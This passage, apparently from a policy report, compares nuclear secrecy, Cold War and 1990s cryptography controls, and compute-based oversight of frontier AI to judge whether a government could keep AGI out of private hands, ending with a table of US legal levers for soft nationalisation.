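No company had yet agreed to build a plant. A diffusion plant would cost about a billion dollars and might be obsolete before it had paid for itself, and the government might keep competing from plants it had already built. The commission also still classified the detailed cost figures that a company would need to show its investors. In December 1975, after the government had run the industry alone for thirty years, Robert Seamans, the head of the commission's successor agency, was still asking Congress to support a presidential plan to bring in private firms (Seamans,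 1975, *Statement on the Proposed Nuclear Fuel Assurance Act of 1975*).

### Can the state own an idea it had no part in?

While it was restricting centrifuge data, the commission tried to settle the more basic question of how the law applied to a company that worked out something about centrifuges by itself, without seeking government money or secrets. Its contracts covered only companies that wanted one or the other.

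In 1947, the attorney general found "considerable indication" that Congress meant Restricted Data to include private work. He suggested that Congress add a few words to the law to remove any doubt, but it never did.

In 1964 the commission's staff drafted a regulation that claimed authority over nuclear information produced by anyone, including people who had never been connected with government atomic work. Sharing this information would require a permit. A long argument followed, which the commission's historian Richard Hewlett reconstructed for the House committee.

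Wayne Barrett, a lawyer at the Justice Department, objected that controlling private people's ideas would be a drastic step, which Congress would have stated plainly if it had intended it. Franklin Parks, for the commission, answered that Barrett was ignoring the mood of 1946, when the public's overriding concern was to protect the secret of the bomb. The New York City Bar Association thought Congress had never considered the matter, because no private research of military importance existed when it passed either Act. It added that the regulation would violate the constitutional right to free speech, and the American Civil Liberties Union agreed.

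The staff then tried to define the forbidden information more precisely, but some of them complained that this left gaps that could allow secrets to be disclosed. After several more drafts, the commissioners postponed the regulation again in January 1969 and never issued it.

Later that year KMS Industries, a research company in Michigan, told the commission that it was exploring nuclear fusion by firing powerful lasers at small pellets of fuel. The same physics might help someone design a hydrogen bomb, so a private company was now producing information that was secret from birth. The commission had no regulation to apply, so it returned to the kind of contract it had used in the 1950s, in which no money changed hands and the company accepted government control of its information. The commission's general counsel had argued in 1967 that requiring private people to sign such contracts would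 be "very unorthodox", because governments normally give orders rather than negotiate.

The arrangement helped the government because a company that has signed a contract cannot easily argue that the law never applied to it. KMS had also approached the commission voluntarily. The arrangement would have been much less useful against someone who wanted to publish.

That case came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, prepared to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government argued that Morland had assembled Restricted Data from public information and his own reasoning, and that the result was secret even if parts were his original work. It did not claim that he had stolen anything or seen classified documents. Judge Robert Warren found that the article contained concepts he could not locate in any public source, and on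 26 March he prohibited its publication.

The government won that ruling but failed to keep the material secret. Someone else published similar material, which made the judge's order pointless, and Morland's article was published too. The lawsuit had also made the leak worse in one respect, because Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, affirmed in a sworn statement that the article was broadly correct. Before that, foreign readers could only guess whether Morland had the physics right. In the final settlement of September 1980, the judge announced that the government would prosecute nobody. The defendants were left with about $250,000 in legal bills.

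The Department of Energy told Congress that the law had worked, because a court had enforced it. Representative Paul McCloskey asked whether the department really relied on the threat of the law, which might fail if anyone challenged it. The department's lawyer replied that this "may very well be true". Judge Warren had never ruled directly on whether information can be born classified, so the department could still use the threat after the case.

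The government used the idea again in 2001. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the Department of Energy classified SILEX, an Australian company's method of enriching uranium with lasers, after deciding that it contained privately generated Restricted Data. This decision covered a single process, whereas the commission had tried and failed to classify such work under a general rule. FAS and other arms control groups believed that SILEX posed particular dangers for the spread of nuclear weapons.

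The companies' behaviour is the most important part of these cases for a private AGI developer. Although the government's legal claim to private ideas was doubtful throughout, firms that hoped for contracts, licences or data mostly gave it what it wanted. The government failed with a magazine that wanted none of these. It had much less success with cryptography, where many of the people involved were academics and hobbyists.

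### How much time the monopoly bought

The Atomic Energy Commission quantified the value of secrecy in a 1964 study, which it summarised for the White House in 1965. It estimated how long different countries would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb using centrifuges, depending on whether they knew what the Americans knew.

| Countries given as examples | Without American knowledge | With American knowledge |
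|---|---|---|
| West Germany, Sweden, Japan, the Netherlands, Italy | About 8 years | About 5 years |
| Brazil, Israel, India, Yugoslavia | About 12 years | About 7 years |
| Egypt, Peru, Pakistan | Probably could not do it alone | About 9 years |

On these figures, perfect secrecy would delay an industrial country by three years and a less industrial one by five. It might stop the weakest countries from ever getting a bomb. These are rough estimates by an agency that had reasons to think its secrets valuable, but they are modest enough to be believable. They cover only secrecy about centrifuges, not the effect of controlling uranium or inspecting plants.

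Secrecy did not fully contain centrifuge technology. In 1960 American diplomats tried to get Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their centrifuge research. News of the talks leaked, and that October the *New York Times* ran a front-page story. The National Security Archive notes that this and other press reports made the centrifuge's potential better known around the world. The three governments did adopt secrecy voluntarily, though the Germans strongly resisted a formal agreement. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, later stole centrifuge designs from the European programme in the Netherlands, beyond the reach of American law. The technology then spread from Pakistan, which the commission had thought incapable of developing a centrifuge on its own, to Iran and North Korea.

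Independent rediscovery also weakened secrecy. FAS reports that the US government declassified some of its historical centrifuge data partly because the physicist R. Scott Kemp had worked on the subject independently. Kemp had published the data in 2009.

Even so, about eighty years after Hiroshima only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and no private group has ever built one. Secrecy explains some of this, but the difficulty of getting fissile material probably explains more. Someone who has read Morland's article would still need plutonium or highly enriched uranium to build a bomb. Chips may play a similar role for AI, but that is a separate question.

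The commission's table suggests another reason. None of the five countries in its first row has built a bomb, although the commission expected that any of them could make the uranium for one within about eight years. India and Pakistan, which it ranked lower, both have the bomb, and Israel almost certainly does. The most capable countries held back because of alliances, treaties and their own politics. They also gave up little, because they could still have nuclear electricity. A country that renounced AGI would give up the commercial product as well as the military one.

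## Cryptography: how government control was tried and given up

Until the mid-1970s the US government had a near-monopoly at home on cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, wanted to keep that position. Over about 25 years officials tried to preserve it through arms-export law, patent law, research grants, technical standards and an encryption chip with a spare key for the police. By January 2000 the government had abandoned most of these efforts, and Americans could publish strong encryption software or sell it to private customers in most of the world. This history is the best precedent for doubting that a state could keep AGI out of private hands.

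### One discovery, made twice

Public-key cryptography gives each user two mathematically linked keys, one public and one private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Strangers can therefore communicate secretly over an open line without first meeting to agree on a key.

Government mathematicians discovered public-key cryptography first. James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, proposed as early as 1970 that such a system was possible, according to the NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*. O'Reilly dates the internal reports that followed to 1973 for Cocks and to 1974 and 1976 for Williamson. GCHQ kept the discovery from the public until December 1997. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, says the British did not see their invention as a way to distribute keys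 and never thought of digital signatures, because someone trying to secure an army doesn't think of the needs of businesses and private people.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea in 1976, unaware of the British work. The next year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised RSA, a practical system of the same kind. They offered a technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for it, according to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014). The NSA regarded the Diffie-Hellman technique as classified, although it accepted that the two men had never seen classified material.

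The NSA even had a chance to stop RSA when it reviewed Rivest's application for the government grant that he later used to develop the system. It approved the application because, according to an internal NSA history, Rivest had worded it too generally for the agency to spot the threat. The reviewers were the government's best experts in the field, and officials trying to recognise a decisive AGI project in advance would have a harder job.

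### The letter of July 1977

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), wrote to the institute, which had published Hellman's papers. He warned that publishing work on encryption might break the arms-export rules, which treated encryption as a munition. Reporters at *Science* discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, the Senate intelligence committee later found that he had written on his own initiative.

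Hellman and two graduate students were due to present their research at Cornell University that October. Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, concluded that they could legally go ahead, because a talk would count as an arms export only on a broad reading of the law, and a prosecution might not survive the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He added that Stanford would defend them in court but could not pay their fines or go to jail for them. Hellman gave the talks himself while the students stood beside him on stage. The government took no action, and by then the affair had drawn the *New York Times*'s attention to the work.

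### Secrecy orders on private inventions

The NSA had firmer legal ground when an inventor applied for a patent. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office sends applications in sensitive fields to defence agencies for review. If an agency head believes that disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security", the patent office must impose a secrecy order. The order withholds the patent and restricts disclosure, and violating it is punishable by a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The strictest orders forbid all disclosure, while some forbid only export. An order lasts a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* notes that the Act applies even when a private person or company owns the invention outright and developed it without government support.

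In April 1978 the NSA used the Act against two groups of private inventors. George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had designed a cipher device to protect computers. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the order he received gave no reason, no end date and no way to appeal. Carl Nicolai and three colleagues had invented the Phasorphone, a voice scrambler for radios and telephones. It cost about $100, far less than similar devices on the market. *Time* reported that the inventors had already turned down NSA research contracts and an offer to become consultants.

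Both cases caused an outcry in the press, and both orders were lifted within months, Davida's in June and Nicolai's in October. Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error. Middle managers had requested it, and the material turned out to have been published already.

Inman had approved the Nicolai order himself, against the advice of some of his own experts. According to the internal history quoted in Vumetric's *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), neither the agency's research directorate nor its communications-security directorate thought the scrambler should be secret. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, noted that so many similar systems were already public that it was "too late to try to close the door". Inman believed the agency should err on the side of national security when its experts disagreed.

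The Act is still in force, and the government uses it more than it did then. Patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* show 6,471 secrecy orders in effect at the end of fiscal 2024. *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), a patent attorney's guide to the orders, gives a later total of 6,543. Both totals exceed the 6,149 orders in effect at the end of 1958, after a rapid rise early in the Cold War.

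Most of these orders cover inventions by the government or its contractors. The patent office separately counts new orders on private inventors, which officials call "John Doe" orders. There were 25 in fiscal 2023, none in 2024 and, by Hansen's count, 18 in 2025. The office does not publish how many John Doe orders remain in force. The NSA requested two of the 356 new orders in 2024 and none in the four years before.

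Inventors seldom fight these orders. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, explains that a petition to lift an order is unlikely to succeed because the applicant may not know why the government picked out the invention. The list of sensitive fields is itself classified. An edition from 1971 included inflatable boats and solar generators. Inventors can claim compensation, but it is hard to prove the value of an invention they were never allowed to sell. The Defense Department received 29 claims from 1945 to 1980, roughly one for every thousand orders that the armed services' patent board had requested. In 2015 two inventors settled with the Air Force for $63,000.

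The Act has a large gap because the patent office can review only what people send it. When Inman defended the Davida order, he said there would have been "no question of a secrecy order" if Davida had simply published in an academic journal. The Act also doesn't cover an AI developer that keeps its training methods as trade secrets or publishes them without seeking a patent.

### Voluntary review, grants and standards

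Inman wanted broader powers, like those the Atomic Energy Act gave the government over nuclear information. He seems to have had a bill drafted, but the NSA's history calls it "dead on arrival". Congress wanted to free American trade from Pentagon restrictions, and the Carter administration was wary of anything that affected academic freedom.

So he asked for cooperation instead. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a group of nine, including mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review and proposed a voluntary system, in which researchers would send papers on cryptography to the NSA when they sent them to a journal, and could ignore the agency's advice. Davida, a member, cast the only dissenting vote, partly because he feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

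By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It raised concerns about two, and the parties settled both cases amicably. Wallerstein thought the arrangement suited cryptography because only a few dozen people worked in the field, most of whom knew each other, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA still worried that an author might publish a major breakthrough before the agency could review it. The system lasted about a decade. Inman recalled that it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied.

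The agency also tried to influence research by funding it. In August 1980 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, told Adleman that it would not pay for parts of his next project. The NSA wanted to fund them instead. Adleman refused, fearing that the NSA would classify his work. That December the NSF approved his proposal after all, on the condition that he report any results that might need classification and wait up to 60 days for a decision before publishing them.

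Technical standards gave the NSA more lasting influence. In the 1970s the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher designed by IBM that banks and other businesses came to use widely. A cipher's key is a string of 0s and 1s, called bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. The NSA wanted IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56, which allowed only 1/256 as many keys as 64 bits would have. Diffie and Hellman campaigned unsuccessfully for a longer key. In 1979 Inman publicly denied that the agency had weakened the standard, but documents declassified later undermined his denial.

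The NSA could influence the encryption most customers got while academics published whatever they liked, because companies were reluctant to build products around a cipher outside the official standard.

### The Clipper chip

By the early 1990s strong encryption was cheap enough to put in an ordinary telephone, and the government tried a different approach. On 16 April 1993 the Clinton White House announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt calls with an 80-bit cipher designed by the NSA. Each chip had its own built-in key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy, an arrangement called key escrow.

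At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's built-in key. Police with legal authority to tap the line could get the two halves of the built-in key from the agencies, combine them to recover the key for the call, and listen. Anyone else who wanted to listen would have to break a cipher much stronger than DES.

Buying a Clipper phone was voluntary, so the plan depended on demand, and few buyers outside the government placed orders. Foreign customers especially had little reason to buy a phone when the US government held its keys. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, also found a flaw in how the receiving chip checked that the block of data was genuine: it used a checksum of only 16 bits. A user could generate random blocks until one passed, after about 65,000 tries on average, and then use the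 NSA's cipher without leaving the police a usable key.

Clipper soon failed in the market. Officials kept promoting escrow for several more years under other names, chiefly "key recovery", and offered companies easier export terms if they built it into their products.

### PGP and the professor who asked permission

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, had meanwhile given the public strong encryption with no spare key. In June 1991 he released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that combined public-key cryptography with a fast conventional cipher. Other people put it on the internet, and copies soon reached users abroad.

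Federal investigators began to look into whether this amounted to exporting a munition without a licence. Prosecutors closed the inquiry in January 1996, after about three years, without charging Zimmermann. PGP kept spreading during that time. In 1995 MIT Press published its source code (the text that programmers write and a computer turns into a working program) as a printed book. The export rules did not restrict printed books, even though a reader abroad could scan the pages and rebuild the software. Volunteers in Europe later did this with a newer version.

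In 1992 Daniel Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley. The department said he did. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that the licensing system was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking.

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and then that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states upheld her ruling by two votes to one. The panel stressed that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. People cannot read model weights in that way, so it is unclear how the panel's reasoning would apply to them.

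*Bernstein v. United States* never produced a final ruling, though it is often remembered as the case that settled the matter. The appeals court agreed to rehear the case with a larger panel and withdrew the 1999 opinion. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and a judge dismissed the rest of the case in 2003, after officials said they would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's work. In April 2000, another federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left the lower court to decide whether the export rules were valid.

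### The export rules give way

For most of the 1990s, American companies could easily export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, took eight days to find the key to a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's web browser, using spare time on his institution's computers.

In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the munitions list and put the Commerce Department in charge of its export. Companies could now export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery. Searching all the 56-bit keys took about 65,000 times as long as searching all the 40-bit keys, but computers were becoming fast enough to do it. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, found a 56-bit DES key in under three days with a machine that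 cost less than $250,000.

The US government made its main concession in January 2000, when new rules let companies export encryption of any key length to non-government customers in most countries after a single technical review. People who published source code freely needed only to notify the government. Some controls remained, including those on sales to foreign governments and embargoed countries, but the government had stopped trying to keep strong encryption from the general public.

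### Which causes the evidence supports

The government could not keep the ideas secret because they were easy to copy. The patent office could order Davida to be silent, but it could not recall papers already in libraries, and once PGP was on computers around the world, a conviction would not have removed it. Ideas could also be discovered independently, as when Diffie and Hellman found what GCHQ had kept secret. Nuclear secrets leaked too, but anyone who read them still needed uranium or plutonium to build a bomb, while anyone with the text of a cipher could use it on an ordinary computer.

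Commercial demand is the best-supported explanation for why officials also gave up control of commercial products. Copying does not explain it, because Netscape and other large companies obeyed the export rules for years, as firms with offices, shareholders and government customers generally do. In the 1970s, Inman recalled, the main buyers of encryption were governments, and the only others he knew of were drug dealers. By the late 1990s people were sending credit-card numbers over the internet, and American software companies had a great deal of money at stake in selling products with stronger keys. The controls ended after this change in demand.

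Foreign suppliers strengthened the companies' case. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. A determined foreign buyer could therefore get encryption elsewhere, though the count doesn't show how many did. The export limits still had some effect because American firms made the browsers and operating systems that most of the world used.

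The Constitution mattered mostly by making officials cautious. It was one reason to doubt that Inman's bill could have worked, and the lawsuits gave the government a motive to loosen its rules before a higher court could strike them down. But no final judgment required the change. The government may have expected to lose in court, or it may have already changed its mind for commercial reasons, and the evidence fits both explanations.

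The government also had conflicting aims. Officials knew from early on that businesses needed encryption to protect themselves from fraud and sabotage, so keeping cryptography secret could itself harm national security. Governments face a similar conflict with AI because they want their own companies and agencies to have the best systems. Frontier AI companies also already have many paying customers, which cryptographers lacked in 1977. But private encryption only made other people's messages harder to read. It didn't give any company power to rival the state's, so officials had less reason to keep control whatever the consequences than they might with AGI.

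### What the delay was worth

The policy failed if the NSA wanted to keep strong encryption from the public for good, but it did rather better if the aim was to go on reading foreign messages for as long as possible. Nearly a quarter of a century passed between Diffie and Hellman's paper and the rules of January 2000, and for much of that time a well-equipped government could break the encryption in ordinary exported products. A state that wanted only to reach AGI first might be satisfied with a much shorter delay.

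It is uncertain how much of this delay the controls caused. Inman said that encryption spread more slowly than he had feared, so the damage to intelligence was smaller, but he attributed this to a lack of buyers: "You had a supply but no demand for it." Hellman added that people who did use good encryption often made mistakes that left their messages easy to read. The controls probably mattered more in the 1990s, when demand existed and companies had to ship weaker versions of their products abroad.

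Support for those weaker versions outlasted the export rules. Many web servers and browsers still accepted short keys long after 2000 so that they could communicate with old export software. In 2015 researchers disclosed two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that let someone who controlled the connection between a browser and a website trick them into using export-grade keys and then break the encryption. The Logjam researchers could compromise connections to 7% of the secure sites among the million most popular on the web.

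Inman later regretted his priorities. After thieves stole parts of the designs for the F-35 fighter jet, he saw weak civilian security as a threat to the country. When asked whether he would make the same decisions again, he said he would have wanted to know how quickly the researchers could get their systems into use.

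## Can AI be controlled at its inputs, as nuclear material is?

Nuclear weapons spread far more slowly than encryption, largely because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, while a cipher needs only an ordinary computer. A state that wanted to keep AGI out of private hands would therefore look for an input that developers need and cannot easily obtain, and the best candidate is compute.

### Nuclear weapons, cryptography and AI compared

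| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Cryptography | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | None | Advanced chips by the tens of thousands, and electricity for them |
| Ease of copying | Easy for designs, impossible for the material | Easy for the complete product | Easy for weights, but heavy use still takes many chips |
| Commercial value | None for weapons, considerable for reactors | Small in the 1970s, very large by the late 1990s | Very large already |
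| Visibility of the work | High for diffusion plants, low for centrifuges | Almost none | High for the largest sites, low for small ones |
| The state's own lead | Complete at first | A few years, held in secret | None, since companies lead |
| Legal protection for those who do it | Little, though the state's claim to private ideas is doubtful | Some, since courts treated source code as speech | Ordinary property rights, with no settled free-speech protection for weights |

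Two cases can't show which of the conditions matters most, because the cases differ on nearly all of them. They do show that a government's lead is not enough to keep control, since academics overtook the British and American agencies in cryptography.

Nuclear technology became harder to contain once centrifuges made enrichment plants easier to hide, and officials gave up control of commercial encryption once businesses wanted it. Business demand loosened nuclear law too, but enrichment remained a separate step that the government could keep for itself. AI has no equivalent step, so a company allowed to train the best commercial model is also allowed to train one that worries the army.

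A state might be able to keep control of AI through compute, but AI's commercial value gives the state a reason not to.

### From the chip factory to the data centre

Training a frontier model takes so much arithmetic that only a very large machine can finish in a useful time. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. One H100 would need more than 3,000 years to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's law. Finishing in three months takes roughly 30,000 of them, with connections fast enough for them to work as one machine.

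Such chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *Publications*, a running list of findings from the research group Epoch AI. Very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs its own chips and Google designs its chips with Broadcom's help, but both rely mainly on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to produce them. TSMC needs machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. A few governments could therefore find out where nearly every new advanced chip goes, or stop the supply.

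In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an inspection scheme based on this concentration. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Under their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, officials would track new chips from the factory. They would look for older ones through sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers, then monitor how the owners use them.

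Controlling AI through its chips would mean tracking a great deal of hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. Some chips already reach China despite American limits on sales. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips there through Malaysia. Unlike reactor fuel, chips aren't used up as they run, so those sold before a clampdown would keep working for years.

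Chip scarcity is still a constraint. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, runs on the company's own chips. Epoch AI estimates that it has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which Epoch ranks as the world's largest by that measure.

The largest data centres are conspicuous. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of electrical power for computing hardware. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. New Carlisle had passed Colossus 2, the largest in September, at about 946 megawatts. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs about $38 billion to build and another $0.9 billion a year to run.

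Outsiders can measure these sites without going in. Epoch AI's researchers study satellite images, building permits and company filings, and often infer a site's power from its visible cooling equipment. Epoch AI reports that at Colossus 2 in June 2026, the cooling equipment suggested about 850 megawatts, the power supply about 900, and a company filing at least 830. The group expects about four in five of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Estimates this precise are enough to find a frontier project, but not to learn what it is training.

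Smaller sites are harder to find, especially those below 100 megawatts, and better chips make this gap in detection more serious each year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that Colossus 2 would have the computing power of 1.4 million H100s in 2026. If a 100-megawatt site were nearly as efficient as Colossus 2, it would match more than 100,000 H100s, which was the size of the leading data centres in mid-2024. Running at 40% of its peak, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month. A government has better ways to find such a site than a research group does, because it can demand records from the electricity supplier.

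A government doesn't need to control chips to stop a company it already knows about, such as OpenAI, because it can order the company to stop training. Chip controls matter for groups the government hasn't noticed and for groups in countries that won't cooperate.

### How closely other developers follow

The need for chips limits who can reach the frontier first, but it has not kept other developers far behind. Raschka measures the gap by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

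The gaps at release show no clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came out 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days behind in mid-2026. Meanwhile, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity, one of the abilities governments care about most. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) bases its estimate on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

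The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by roughly four to six months when the questions were public and eight to ten months when they were private. The longer estimate is probably closer to the truth, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident.

Anthropic's handling of one model gives a rough idea of what withholding a system achieves. In spring 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Zhipu's open-weight model had similarly strong abilities, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated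 tests. These researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but the five-month gap fits the independent estimates reasonably well. The defenders had used that time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, so even a short delay had some value.

These lags are an uncertain guide to what would happen under a block. Followers can read what the leaders publish, train on the outputs of the leaders' models, and avoid approaches that have already failed. If a government stopped the leaders, followers would have to do more of the work themselves and would probably slow down.

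The followers are also mostly companies with offices and data centres, so their own governments could stop them. Anyone who copies a model's weights still needs computers to run them. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) describes how Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers in July 2026, three days after unveiling Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Other organisations could host the model once Moonshot published the weights, but they needed their own chips.

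### What falling prices do to a block

A small group that cannot afford an AI capability today may soon be able to. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year.

Suppose that some very large job costs $1 billion to run on today's AI, perhaps a year of research by a huge team of AI agents. At that rate the same job would cost:

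- about $77 million after one year,
- about $5.9 million after two years,
- about $455,000 after three years.

A job that only a government or a giant company can pay for would be within reach of a small firm in three years.

The decline isn't steady. For a newly reached level of performance, Roodman and Bye found that the cost first falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later at only 4.7-fold. If the rate slowed smoothly from the first figure to the second and then stayed there, the job would cost about $27 million after one year, $2.8 million after two and $600,000 after three. The cost after three years is similar to what a steady decline would give, but much more of the fall comes in the first year, when a government might still be deciding what to do.

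*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of the annual fall that range from 3.23-fold, on one set of competition mathematics problems, to as much as 1,000-fold in other comparisons. At 3.23-fold, the billion-dollar job would still cost about $30 million after three years. Benchmarks also consist mostly of short questions with known answers, and the cost of long, unsupervised work may fall more slowly.

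These figures are all prices for running models. **The cost of training a model with the same abilities may not fall at the same rate.** Part of the drop in running prices may come from competition, since Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance. Competition of this kind doesn't lower costs for a group that has to train its own model.

Developers can even make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training. A small model costs less to run than a large one, and training it on more data can make up for some of its smaller size. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the amount of training data per parameter (parameters are the numbers a model calculates with) has grown about threefold a year in open-weight models since 2022. By 2025, developers were using about 20 times as much data per parameter in recent models as a well-known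 2022 study recommended for getting the best performance from a fixed training budget. They were accepting higher training costs in exchange for lower running costs.

The cost of staying at the frontier is rising fast. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These figures include serving customers as well as training, but they suggest why a group that can afford to match last year's models may still be far from building the first AGI.

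### How long a block might last

If the United States stopped its own companies and China did not, Chinese developers would take about three months to catch up with American ones on Raschka's measure, or six to seven months in cybersecurity. Scher and colleagues also estimate about six months. Catching up could take longer, because American companies may have stronger models that they haven't released. These estimates cover only the time needed to catch up, and nobody knows how far AGI is beyond that point.

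A block by both countries would last longer. Scher and colleagues think the closest developer elsewhere would probably need a couple of years to catch up, unless the two governments enforced the ban worldwide, which their control over chips would help them do.

A government is in a much worse position if the weights of a dangerous model are already public or stolen. A private group then only needs to run the model, and the 13-fold figure applies directly. Large-scale use might stay out of reach for two or three years, but anyone with access to enough chips could start small-scale use at once. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year.

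If the weights stay secret, a group must wait until it can afford to train the system itself. If training costs *C* today, the group can spend *B*, and the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, the wait is log(*C*/*B*) / log *r* years. For a $1 billion system and a group with $1 million, that is 2.7 years if training costs fall as fast as running costs, or 6.3 years if they fall threefold each year, a rate chosen only for illustration. If training costs did not fall at all, the group could never afford it. The calculation assumes that somebody has already shown how to build the system, which would not be true of AGI if governments acted before anyone had built it.

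Training costs would probably keep falling as long as people kept finding better methods, so Scher and colleagues would restrict some AI research as well as chips. They would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². A thousand H100s running at 40% of peak speed could reach the upper limit in about a month and would fit in one hall of an ordinary data centre. Herd thinks that limiting the spread of AGI would be harder if it turned out to need little compute, and possible only if governments started early enough. As methods improved, a government maintaining a block would have to keep lowering its limits and searching for smaller groups of chips.

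## What US law lets the government take, direct or own

A US president who wanted control of a frontier developer could buy its services like any other customer, and could probably get served before the others. Ordering the company to change its model would be legally doubtful. Taking the company over would almost certainly require an act of Congress and a very large payment. Herd's view that existing law is broad enough for the government to take control of AGI is therefore about half right, since the law gives the government broad power to use a company's products but much less power to take ownership of the company.

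### The levers of soft nationalisation

Cheng and Katzke list thirteen sets of levers that Washington could combine in a soft nationalisation. The table gives the mildest and strongest forms of seven of them. Cheng and Katzke left the legal questions for later work, so the last column is a separate assessment of the law as it stood in December 2026.

| Lever | Mildest form | Strongest form | Legal basis now |
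|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Reports on incidents and usage | Permanent officials inside the company | Existing law for some reports, consent or a new law for resident officials |
| Management | Government advisers | Government-appointed executives | Consent or a new law |
| Training | Reports of large training runs | A ban above some threshold | Existing law for some reports, a new law for a general ban |
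| Customers | A list of the largest customers | A government agency as sole distributor | Export controls for foreign customers, otherwise mostly a new law |
| Chips | A register of chips | State ownership of the main computing clusters | Some power to allocate chips, a new law for ownership |
| Staff | Security clearances | Compulsory work for the government | Contract terms for clearances, something close to conscription for the rest |
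| Shares | A small minority stake | A full buyout | Agreement, plus money from Congress |

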